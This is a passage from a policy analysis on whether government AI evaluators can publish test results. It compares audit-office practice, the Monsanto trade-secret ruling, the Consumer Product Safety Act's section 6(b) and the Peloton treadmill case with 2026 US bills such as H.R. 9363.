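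Republican leaders had skipped the commission. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, notes that the commission had met before each of the three previous appointments. The last two times, its members failed to agree, and each party sent the President its own list. In 1998 President Clinton nominated David Walker, who was on both lists. This time, staff of the Senate committee handling the nomination asked some Democratic offices for names one afternoon and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months.

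The committee had approved Ueland by 1 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping the nomination out of a single vote on many nominees, according to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026).

A 15-year term protects an independent auditor from the President, but it would also protect one who favoured the President's side. If the Senate confirms Ueland in December, the term will run until 2041. Ueland would still have to carry out the evaluations that committees requested, but would have the final say over their wording. Britain's rule guards better against a partisan appointment, because the Prime Minister needs the committee chair's agreement to proceed with an appointment.

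The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, also has powers that nobody can force them to use. One is the power to sue the administration for withholding funds (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Members of both parties have urged GAO to sue, but it has not.

### The international standard

In 2007, the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the association of national audit offices, endorsed the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, which sets out eight principles. The sixth is the freedom to decide the content and timing of audit reports and to publish them. Under the fifth, governments should not restrict audit offices from reporting their results, and the law should require the offices to report at least once a year.

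INTOSAI describes these principles as an ideal, and a government that ignores them breaks no treaty. Neither UK AISI nor the US centre would meet the sixth principle. The yearly reporting requirement is also a weak template for AI evaluations, because a general summary would satisfy it.

### Agreeing the facts with the audited body

An auditor has to check a draft with the people it criticises, because they know things the auditor does not. *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), which is British government guidance, says that the National Audit Office discusses its emerging findings and conclusions with a department before drafting a report. The office then "seeks to agree factual accuracy" with the department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

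In a letter refusing a request for two drafts, the National Audit Office (2024) explained that it clears the facts in a report so that MPs can concentrate on the issues instead of arguing about whether the report is correct. Otherwise, a department's officials could spend a committee hearing disputing a cost figure and never have to explain why the cost had doubled.

A department may use a discussion of facts to win gentler conclusions. Officials can argue that "the project failed" is inaccurate because some of it worked, and an auditor with a deadline may settle for "the project faced challenges". The early discussions are riskier because they cover conclusions as well as facts and take place before there is a draft to compare with the final report.

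A 2011 dispute supports both sides of the argument. The NAO published a critical report on the navy's new aircraft carriers without the Ministry of Defence's agreement. Liam Fox, the Defence Secretary, was "disappointed" that the NAO had not produced an agreed report, according to Accountancy Age's *NAO slammed for failing to check report with MOD*. The NAO replied that it had accepted amendments until the previous evening, when it had to finalise the text in time for a committee hearing. So the department could not veto the report, but it did obtain changes, and readers were not told what they were. The government had also failed to give the NAO cabinet papers on the carriers, despite the NAO's rights under the 1983 Act.

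In the *Transparency report 2024-25* (2025) of the National Audit Office (NAO), 95% of senior officials from the bodies that the NAO audits call it independent. This suggests that departments do not routinely dictate its findings, but officials who had won softer wording might give the same answer. In the same report, 87% of MPs say that the NAO is effective at helping Parliament hold the government to account. That is slightly better evidence, since MPs have less reason to want gentle reports, but most of them never see a draft.

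Auditors probably soften some findings because they negotiate with the same departments year after year. The extent is unknown, and outsiders can't easily measure it because the NAO refuses to release drafts. The NAO argues that drafts are unfinished and would distract from the final report. That is reasonable, but the NAO could list the important changes without releasing the drafts.

Under Section 718 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, when an agency's comments on a draft lead to a significant change in a finding, conclusion or recommendation, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) must state the change and the reason for it in its final report. GAO may give an agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not delay a report because an agency has failed to reply. The members of Congress who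 requested the work can also see the draft sent to the agency, so they can check what changed.

When GAO audits a bank regulator, including the Federal Reserve, it must also print the agency's written comments in the final report. Readers can then see which objections GAO rejected and which it accepted, much as they can from the parties' public submissions in an air accident investigation.

This rule would suit AI evaluations well. An evaluator that replaced a success rate with a vaguer phrase after hearing from the developer would have to disclose the change and explain why. This might deter developers from requesting changes merely because they dislike a number, without harming those with a good reason. The rule would not cover any softening agreed before the first draft, and the evaluator would have to judge which changes are significant.

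### The BBC and the confidentiality undertaking

The NAO's statutory right to see documents did not extend to the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, although the BBC received more than £3 billion of public money a year. MPs and the BBC had argued over this for years. Under terms negotiated after the BBC's charter was renewed in 2006, the NAO could study the BBC's value for money only if the BBC Trust, the broadcaster's governing body, invited it to, and the Trust published the results.

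The National Audit Office's *The efficiency of radio production at the BBC* (2009), one of these studies, found that presenters accounted for three-quarters of the cost of the BBC's breakfast and drive-time shows, and for a larger share of costs on its top shows than at comparable commercial stations. The auditors asked for a breakdown of the pay of presenters and other staff on selected programmes, as Battisby reported in *Spending watchdog condemns BBC pay secrecy*.

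The BBC would provide the figures only if the NAO signed a non-disclosure agreement. The BBC cited data protection law and confidentiality clauses in its contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *BBC slammed for blocking NAO request*. The NAO refused to sign, and the BBC Trust published the report in February 2009.

The NAO did not sign the undertaking, which might have stopped it from telling Parliament what it had found. If it had signed, other organisations could have asked for the same terms. But signing would have let the auditors study the figures and perhaps give an overall verdict on whether the BBC was paying too much, without publishing anyone's salary. It would also have respected the presenters' contracts, which they had agreed to on the understanding that their pay would stay private. METR, by contrast, did sign OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement.

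The NAO was able to refuse because it had powerful supporters. In June 2009 the Committee of Public Accounts condemned the restrictions on the auditors. Its chairman, Edward Leigh, called the arrangement "highly unsatisfactory" in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *BBC radio production efficiency report* (2009). In February 2010, MPs were still attacking the Trust for trying to negotiate the terms on which it dealt with Parliament, according to openDemocracy's *A cat and mouse game*.

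The BBC later gave way on most of this. City AM's *BBC opens up its books* reported a deal that would let the NAO inspect the broadcaster's contracts with senior executives and other companies. The deal still let the BBC withhold the figures for its stars' pay, which had caused the argument.

An AI evaluator that refused a developer's secrecy terms might get similar help from a parliamentary committee, but the developer could respond by cancelling the next test. A provision in the 1983 Act could be adapted to strengthen the evaluator's position. It applies to some bodies that the NAO audits under an agreement between the body and a minister. If such an agreement does not allow value-for-money examinations, the auditor general can require the minister to use "best endeavours" to obtain that right. A similar clause could oblige ministers to seek publication rights for UK AISI whenever it negotiates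 access to a model, though the developer could still refuse.

### The immigration inspector

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines the Home Office, the department that controls Britain's borders. The inspector sends reports to the department, which decides when to publish them. On 20 February 2024 the Home Secretary, James Cleverly, dismissed the inspector, David Neal, a month before Neal's term ended. At that point 14 inspection reports and one annual report were unpublished, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *One-off session with the former Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration* (2024).

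The backlog dated to April 2023, so the oldest report had waited about ten months. The Jersey Evening Post's *Government promises to publish delayed reports after border watchdog sacked* adds that the Home Office had also faced criticism for delaying the reports of Neal's predecessors.

The day before the dismissal, the Daily Mail published an interview in which Neal warned that hundreds of high-risk flights had landed in Britain without checks by border officers. Neal also revealed that the Home Office had issued 275 visas for a care home that did not exist. According to Civil Service World, Neal cited the department's failure to publish the reports and a strong public interest in releasing the information.

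The Home Office said that Neal had broken the terms of appointment and lost the Home Secretary's confidence. It also disputed the claim about flights, telling The Independent that London City airport had recorded its data in a way that made low-risk flights look high-risk. If that was right, the department had a legitimate correction to make, and a comment period would have been the place to make it. But correcting one set of figures could hardly explain why 15 reports were late.

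Publication sped up once the dispute was public. The Home Office promised to release the reports but set no deadline. About three weeks after the dismissal, the chair of another parliamentary committee noted that 13 of the 15 were out, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Most reports evidently did not need many more months of preparation. Two more followed in March, on care visas and London City airport, the subjects Neal had raised with the press, as EIN reported in *David Neal details ‘shocking’ findings over care visas and border security*.

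The Home Office does not seem to have removed the harshest language. In one of the published reports, Neal wrote that the protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient", according to EIN. The delay may have made it unnecessary to soften the reports, because a blunt report does less damage when the conditions it describes are a year old.

The department also had influence over whether Neal stayed in the post. In 2023 the government decided not to renew Neal's appointment after officials complained that the reports were "excessively critical". An inspector who wants a second term has a reason to soften criticism, which is why it is useful that auditors general serve a single term. After the dismissal the post stayed empty until June 2024, when David Bolt, Neal's predecessor, returned as interim inspector.

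UK AISI and the US centre are more like the inspector than the NAO or GAO, as the White House showed when it halted the centre's reports. A law could give ministers a fixed period to check a report and request redactions, after which the evaluator could publish it without their approval. The government's website recorded the 14 inspection reports Neal had submitted, so journalists and MPs could count the missing ones. Neither Britain nor the United States keeps a comparable public record of finished AI evaluations.

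## Laws that limit what an agency may disclose about a company

An evaluator that could publish without a minister's approval would still have to obey the laws that protect companies' information. In the United States, how far those laws reach depends partly on where the information came from. An evaluation file contains material the developer handed over, such as model weights, training details and internal test results, as well as what the evaluator observed by running the model, mainly scores and transcripts, and the conclusions it drew. METR's terms with OpenAI treated all of this as "non-public information". But readers mostly need the scores and conclusions, while the developer's most valuable secrets are in the material it handed over.

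### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Justice Department manual for prosecutors, lists trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work" among the information the Act covers. Model weights and unpublished training methods would almost certainly qualify.

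The Act can also cover secrets that an evaluator discovers for itself, because it applies to information that reaches an employee "by reason of any examination or investigation", as quoted in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*. If a test made an unreleased model reveal the confidential instructions its developer had written for it, the fact that nobody at the company had handed them over would not make them safe to publish.

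Scores are harder to call trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court used a common definition of a trade secret as information that a business uses and that may give it an advantage over competitors who lack it. If a competitor learned that a model's safeguards had failed in 40% of attacks, it could not use the figure to build a better model. The developer might lose sales because customers had learned of a fault, but that is a different kind of harm. The evaluator's conclusions are even safer to publish, unless the explanation reveals a secret. Even so, words such as "operations" are vague, so an official risks prosecution by publishing a borderline result but not by withholding it.

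The head of an agency cannot remove this risk by approving the report, because the Act applies to formal agency decisions as well as to leaks. Congress can remove it by passing a statute that authorises an evaluator to publish its scores and conclusions, because the Act forbids only disclosures "not authorized by law". Congress has similarly let the National Transportation Safety Board disclose some trade secrets for safety reasons.

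When somebody requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which can mean a company. For decades, courts asked whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future, as Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains.

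In 2019 the Supreme Court replaced that test in a case about food stamp spending at individual grocery stores. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that meets these conditions need not show that disclosure would hurt it. A broad secrecy clause in an access agreement provides that assurance, so a clause agreed to satisfy one developer may also block later requests from journalists.

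Exemption 4 is a weaker reason to withhold test results than to withhold data the developer submitted. Government staff who run a test produce the score themselves and do not, in any ordinary sense, obtain it from the developer. The developer might argue that everything its model writes comes from the company, but by that reasoning a laboratory that measured a car's braking distance would have obtained the result from the carmaker. The developer's argument is stronger for transcripts of an unreleased model's output, which might reveal how the model works. The evaluator also produces the conclusions, although passages that repeat submitted data could be exempt.

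Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not forbid it to publish. A contract can be much more restrictive, because the parties can agree to keep even scores and conclusions confidential.

### *Monsanto* and the cost of a promise

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them in the United States. This required submitting data on health, safety and the environment, which had cost the company more than $23.6 million to develop. In 1978 Congress authorised the EPA to disclose most such data, even if this revealed trade secrets, and to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids.

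The Supreme Court first held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's trade secrets, because Missouri law treated trade secrets as property and an owner can sell one or place it in a trust. It also recognised that disclosure destroys a trade secret's value as property, because that value lies in competitors not having it. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after disclosure.

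The Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The answer depended on the date:

| Date of submission | Law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Silent on disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Guaranteed secrecy for trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, if it broke the guarantee |
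| From 1 October 1978 | Allowed disclosure of most safety data | No |

Monsanto could cite only the Trade Secrets Act as a reason to expect that its earliest data would stay confidential. The Court replied that the Act punishes government employees for unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee that the government will never authorise it. Because pesticides had long worried the public, a manufacturer should have realised that Congress might one day favour disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing the earliest data would also be a taking.

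Between 1972 and 1978, the government made an explicit promise, and Monsanto invested and submitted data in reliance on it. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted data. It objected that the government was making it surrender property in return for a licence. The Court ruled that a company has not suffered a taking if it knows the conditions and voluntarily submits data to gain the economic advantages of registration, as long as the conditions are rationally connected to a legitimate government interest.

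Even for the 1972–78 data, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using its new powers, and the Court held that the lower court had been wrong to block disclosure. The promise only allowed Monsanto to seek compensation. The Court left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs to be sure that a product is safe.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because American developers do not need a government test to sell a model, so they get no licence in return for their information. This difference hardly helps a developer if testing is voluntary, because the developer can read the publication terms and decline. It might help if Congress ordered developers to hand over secrets without making this a condition of selling the model or offering any other benefit. A court might then be less willing to find that a developer had accepted disclosure in exchange for something.

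### What a new statute should settle first

A statute on AI testing should therefore specify, before any developer submits a model under it, that the evaluator will publish the model's name, its main scores and the conclusions. This would give the developer the kind of notice that defeated Monsanto's claim over its later data, and would provide the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires for disclosure.

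The statute could protect a short list of submitted material, such as weights, source code and training methods. A developer would have to mark this material when submitting it, and the evaluator would decide whether the marks were justified. The statute should not protect a score just because the evaluator used a marked document to design the test.

Officials should have no power to promise more secrecy than the statute allows. Otherwise a single access agreement could put a developer in Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978, entitled to rely on a promise that the government later wanted to break. Congress would also have to limit the existing joint research law, which lets a federal laboratory agree to protect results for up to five years.

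The US centre's existing agreements may already contain such promises. The simplest solution would be to apply the new rules only to tests that begin after the statute takes effect. If Congress also wanted the centre's older results published, it might have to compensate some developers, but only for disclosing trade secrets, because a developer would struggle to show that it owned the centre's opinion of its model.

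### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

Trade secret law protects information that a company owns. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act protects a company's reputation from mistakes by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates about 15,000 types of product, including toys, cribs and treadmills. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Public disclosure of information*, covers almost anything the commission wants to publish that would let readers easily identify a manufacturer. With some exceptions, it applies whether the information came from the company or from the commission's own laboratory or analysis.

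The agency must send the company a summary of the information and normally wait 15 days before publishing, so that the company can comment. The agency must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is "fair in the circumstances" and serves the purposes of the Act. If the company calls a document inaccurate and the agency still wants to release it, the agency must give the company another five days' notice. The company can use that time to ask a federal court to stop the release, and the court may do so if the agency did not take those reasonable steps.

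The agency can ask the court for a fast decision, which is due within 30 days. Two notice periods and a fast lawsuit could delay a warning by about 50 days, plus the time the agency needs to consider the company's comments. To shorten the notice periods, the agency must publish a finding that public health and safety requires it.

A stricter rule applies to the reports companies must file about possibly dangerous defects in their own products. The agency generally cannot disclose such a report unless it has issued a formal complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent or published a health and safety finding. A company can therefore offer its consent, or a recall, in return for milder wording.

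The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that section 6(b) also covers releases under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* notes. A journalist who requests accident records may therefore have to wait while the agency consults every company the records identify. Congress added the second notice and the right to sue in 1981, then shortened both notice periods in 2008.

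### The Peloton warning, day by day

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear. According to agency staff in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the company had received reports of this since December 2018, had begun moving a warning label to the rear, and had considered adding a guard there.

On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died after becoming trapped under one of its treadmills. It told the agency the next day. On 9 March the agency asked for a full report within two weeks, according to a timeline in The Washington Post's *As stock slides, treadmill accidents pit Peloton against safety regulators* (2021). Peloton confirmed the timeline's dates.

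Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, told customers about the death in a letter on 18 March, as Gurman (2021) reported in *Peloton says treadmill accident led to death of child*. Foley also mentioned "a small handful" of other incidents in which children had been hurt. The agency had not known the letter was coming. On 19 March it asked Peloton for a complete list of incidents and the families' contact details. Peloton supplied these on 29 March but left out the details of the dead child's family, saying the family had asked for privacy. After two weeks of trying to persuade the company, the commissioners voted on 12 April to subpoena the information. They gave Peloton 24 hours, and it complied.

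The two sides were also discussing the wording and timing of a public warning, according to Bloomberg News' *Peloton, Regulator in Talks on Treadmill Warning, WaPo Reports* (2021). They disagreed about whether the product or its users were to blame for the accidents, as Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) explained. The Post revealed the dispute on Friday 16 April.

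The agency issued its warning the next day, without Peloton's agreement. It published a health and safety finding, reported 39 incidents and told people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. A Peloton spokesperson told Good Morning America that 23 of the incidents involved children, 15 objects and one a pet. The notice appears in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). Section 6(b) required the agency to include Peloton's reply that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading".

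Peloton (2021) denied trying to delay the warning and said it had offered to make a joint announcement. On 18 April Foley told customers that the company had "no intention" of recalling the treadmill, and its shares fell 7% the following day. On 5 May it agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills after all. By then it had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the treadmill, 29 of them involving injured children. Peloton's shares closed down 15%, according to Fortune (2021).

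In a settlement published in January 2023, Peloton agreed to pay $19.1 million without admitting fault. Most of the money was for reporting the danger late. Agency staff alleged there had been more than 150 reports by 4 March 2021, almost four times the number in the agency's warning six weeks later.

Section 6(b) explains only part of the 44 days between Peloton's first report and the warning. The agency spent much of that time trying to get information from the company. The death was public after two weeks, and the agency could have published its health and safety finding sooner. But it had to show Peloton a summary before warning the public, while it also wanted the company to agree to a recall.

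*Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall* (Adler, 2021) calls section 6(b) a "gag order" that forces the agency to negotiate, often for weeks, before issuing any warning. The statute requires the agency to give the company notice and a chance to comment, but not to get its agreement. The agency still has reasons to bargain, because a company that refuses a voluntary recall can force the agency to go to court.

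### Delay or protection from unfair harm

*Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, collects evidence against section 6(b). In 2014 the agency sent companies 6,639 notices of planned disclosures, almost all by post. It overruled companies' claims of inaccuracy in 203 cases, about 3% of the number of notices. These figures don't measure how often the agency dropped a passage or decided from the start not to name a product.

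The agency's handling of the Rock 'n Play, a Fisher-Price infant sleeper, suggests that it sometimes avoids naming products. In May 2018 it warned parents about "inclined sleep products" but named none, although it knew of deaths linked to such products. It later mistakenly sent the magazine Consumer Reports unredacted data showing that it knew of at least 19 deaths connected with the Rock 'n Play. The agency and Fisher-Price named the sleeper the day before the magazine published its story in April 2019, and Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers within days. Gregg thought section 6(b) was the likely reason for the vague warning, but no document proves this.

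Gregg also found that courts had generally sided with the agency when companies tried to stop a disclosure. In 1982, a judge refused to block a press release about four squeeze toys similar to ones that infants had choked on. In a 1989 case about dolls, the court found that the agency had violated section 6(b) but refused to order a retraction because the press release was accurate. Gregg concluded that companies used the section to delay disclosure rather than to correct errors. The cases also suggest that the agency could disclose more readily, since it usually won.

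Gregg calls the section "an effective veto". Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a fact sheet on a law firm's website that gives industry's case, counters that the agency always makes the final decision and can shorten the notice period in an emergency. It attributes late warnings to the agency's own procedures. Lawsuits are rare, partly because suing draws attention to the information the company wants to keep quiet.

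Companies must report products that might be dangerous, often before anyone knows whether they are. The fact sheet's best argument is that publishing every such report would give companies a reason to wait until they were certain. Many investigations find no hazard, and a false alarm can ruin a small manufacturer. The fact sheet mentions cases in which an agency's mistake destroyed the market for a product, but does not name them.

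These are good reasons to keep an unverified report confidential for a while, but they are less persuasive for results that an agency has produced and checked itself. Peloton had this confidentiality, yet agency staff say it waited more than two years to report. A law on AI could shield developers' early incident reports for a limited time but let evaluators publish their own test results after one short comment period. It could copy section 6(b)'s rules on printing the company's reply and retracting errors prominently, but leave out the right to sue before publication.

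Members of Congress introduced bills to repeal section 6(b) five days after the Peloton warning. The law firm Crowell & Moring cautioned manufacturers in *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* that the agency had already become more aggressive in issuing warnings on its own authority. Section 6(b) was still in force in August 2025, when the agency withdrew changes to its disclosure rules that it had first proposed in 2014, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Shelves Plans to Tweak Consumer Safety Info Rules* (2025).

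### Who may withhold dangerous findings

An evaluator may also need to withhold methods of attack that no company owns. The pesticide law in Monsanto's case let the EPA disclose safety data but not manufacturing processes, unless the head of the agency found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI law could similarly let an agency disclose test results but not methods of attack.

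If the information is classified, officials elsewhere in the executive branch may make the decision, as the director of the National Security Agency does under the June 2026 executive order. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A rule like this has little effect unless someone outside the agency can check how officials apply it.

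A person who requests classified records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if the agency refuses, and the judge may read the records in private. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than the model stays on the market. A lawsuit also helps only people who know or guess that a test took place.

An evaluator's decision to leave out dangerous but unclassified details may go unreviewed. Section 6(b) requires the product safety agency to publish a finding before it can warn the public early. An AI law could reverse this by requiring the evaluator to publish a finding whenever it withheld something. The evaluator might state that it had removed two passages on biological methods, name the official responsible and give a date for reconsidering the decision. This would let readers know that the report was incomplete while telling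 an attacker almost nothing.

Congressional committees could check the removed passages themselves. The Consumer Product Safety Act does not authorise the agency to withhold information from the committees responsible for it. Schakowsky (2021), who chaired a House subcommittee, cited this provision in a letter asking whether section 6(b) had slowed the Peloton investigation. A committee with the same right to see AI evaluations could compare the full report with the public one to see whether officials had removed a dangerous method or just an embarrassing score. Its members and staff would need security clearance for some of the material.

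A committee led by the President's party might not want to see a finding that an agency has withheld. For companies' reports on certain lawsuits over deaths and injuries, the Act addresses this by letting either the committee's chair or its senior minority member request the material. A similar rule for AI evaluations would let the opposition see a withheld finding without the majority's permission.

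## Bills in the US Congress on AI testing and publication

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that could give the US centre clear legal authority to publish its findings. The most advanced was H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June, nine days after the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had halted the centre's public reports. The bill would let the centre's director publish evaluations but forbid the release of information supplied by a company without that company's consent.

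The House Science Committee approved the bill a week later, after replacing its whole text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June.

### What H.R. 9363 provides

The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. In practice, this would give the existing centre a legal basis and rename it again. The Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint its director.

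Subsection (c)(1) lists the director's duties. Subparagraph (B) requires the director to set up a process for developers outside hostile countries to sign voluntary agreements to have their systems evaluated. Subparagraph (C) requires the director to evaluate important AI systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", which include China. Subparagraph (C) also covers security flaws and any other AI system the director considers relevant.

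A later paragraph, headed "Optional publication", provides that the director "may" publish any evaluation made under subparagraph (C), "as the Director determines appropriate". The director would not have to publish an evaluation, announce a test, meet a deadline or explain a decision to withhold a report. The drafters wrote "shall" elsewhere in the bill when they wanted publication to be compulsory, as with the centre's definition of the systems it covers.

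Under subsection (e), any information that a "covered entity" shares with the director, or provides for this work, must stay private unless that entity consents to its release. The rule has no time limit and no exception for public safety, and a company can block the release by not replying. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must also consult companies before it publishes, but only for a fixed period.

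The same information would be exempt from freedom of information requests under Exemption 3, which lets agencies withhold what another statute protects. A company would not have to show that it customarily kept the information private, which Exemption 4 requires. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the company's related activities.

"Covered entity" includes organisations that can evaluate advanced systems as well as those that build them. If METR gave the director its findings about an OpenAI model, the bill would require the director to get METR's consent, but not OpenAI's, before publishing them. METR's contract with OpenAI might still stop METR from consenting, or from sharing the findings with the director at all.

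### A disputed result under the bill

Suppose a developer signs a voluntary agreement and lends the centre an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model breaks into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The director wants to publish that figure, and the developer objects.

The director has the better argument that the score is not information the developer "provided". In the ordinary sense of the word, the developer provided only the model, and the centre wrote the task, ran it and counted the successes. The developer could argue that it provided the score too, because the centre could not have obtained it without the model. But Congress has used wider language when it wanted to protect what officials discover for themselves. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, covers information learned through an "examination or investigation". Subsection (e) has no such words, and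 does not mention information "derived from" what a company supplied.

The rest of the report is harder to defend. To explain the score, the centre would have to disclose that the model exists and that it tested a version without safeguards, both of which the developer told it. The developer may also have explained how the model works, and the evaluators would want to mention this if it affected the result. The director might be allowed to publish the score of "six of ten" but not the model's name.

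Courts usually avoid reading one part of a statute so broadly that another part has no effect. That principle would give the director only limited help, because even if subsection (e) covered every result from a supplied model, the director could still publish evaluations of models that the centre had downloaded or bought access to, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The developer's reading would leave the centre roughly where it is now, publishing separate reports on Chinese models but none on American ones.

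A second dispute could arise over the publication power, which covers evaluations under subparagraph (C). The developer might say that this test took place under subparagraph (B), on voluntary agreements, which the publication paragraph does not mention. The director could answer that (B) only sets up the process for making agreements, while (C) contains the instruction to test American systems. It would be strange for Congress to order evaluations of American developers' systems in (C) and mean only those that need no agreement.

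Another clause requires internal review of any publication about an evaluation under "subsection (c)(1)", which includes (B). This suggests that the drafters expected the centre to publish results from voluntary agreements. But it also shows that they knew how to refer to the whole list, so the publication paragraph may name only (C) on purpose. Congress could remove both doubts by extending the publication power to evaluations under voluntary agreements and stating that test results are not information provided by the company.

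Even then, the developer could ask for the agreement to include a veto over publication. The bill does not limit what the director may promise, so before testing began, a director could give up the power to publish in exchange for access.

### Who could still order silence

The bill assigns the decision to publish specifically to the director. Lawyers disagree about whether a superior may make a decision that a statute assigns to a subordinate, or may only dismiss the subordinate. The difference would matter little here, because the bill gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Commerce Secretary could normally remove a director who insisted on publishing. In April 2026, the administration removed the centre's head after four days.

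An order like the one reported in June 2026 would therefore probably still work, because the bill says "may" and a director who obeyed the order would break no law. The bill would still be an improvement, since a director who published anyway could cite a statute, which the centre's head could not do in June. But this would help only if the director were willing to risk the job.

Review inside NIST could also cause delay. The director would have to follow the procedures that NIST's laboratories use for their own publications, as far as the director finds this "practicable and appropriate". Scientific review can catch a faulty test script, and the director could skip a step that was taking too long. But the bill sets no time limit, so a director who wanted to suppress a report could leave it in review.

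The bill does little to help Congress find out if a report is withheld. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but would have no matching right to send them to Congress. The Secretary would send two committees a yearly report on the centre's budget and goals, foreign competition, and new AI capabilities, but would not have to list the evaluations that the centre had completed or withheld.

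### The committee's changes

The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records a vote of 29–0 for the bill. It describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", but some of the changes were substantive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft dated 16 June, would have required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute dropped that duty, added the internal review and stopped naming developers separately in the consent rule. Both versions contain the same clause letting the director publish evaluations.

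The committee also adopted three amendments to the substitute, on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. None of the committee's descriptions mentions publication. The committee voted on 25 June, the day before Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible.

Members argued more about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed authorising $100 million and removing a limit of 15 on specially paid technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

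### Two other bills to establish the centre

In April, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a broader bill with Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), or H.R. 8516. Its section on the centre neither grants a power to publish evaluations nor requires a company's consent. The head of NIST or their appointee would run the centre. Companies would not have to share data, and the government could not use any data they did share to regulate them.

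H.R. 8516 may be better for publication than H.R. 9363 because it leaves out the consent rule. NIST can already publish without a specific statute, subject to trade secret law and its agreements. H.R. 8516 would not change that, while H.R. 9363 would add a restriction that no official could waive. However, H.R. 8516 would not give a nervous official the clear legal authority they might want before publishing a borderline result.

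H.R. 8516 also has a scientific integrity clause, which would require the centre to follow policies made under the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 law that called for principles against suppressing or distorting federal scientists' findings. Employees, outside researchers and members of the public could report violations anonymously, so an evaluator could complain if a success rate they had measured was removed from a report. The clause would not force anyone to publish the report, though, and withholding it on security grounds might not count as a violation.

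Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in February with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. Under the bill, the centre would assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies had volunteered. The centre's main purpose would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The bill lists publishing security tools and guidance among the centre's functions, but not publishing the results of tests on particular models.

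### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would establish the US centre in law and block many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Private verifiers would examine developers and report to the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

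In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill relies on private verifiers, so it would not directly change what the US centre may publish, but its publication rules are much stricter than those in H.R. 9363.

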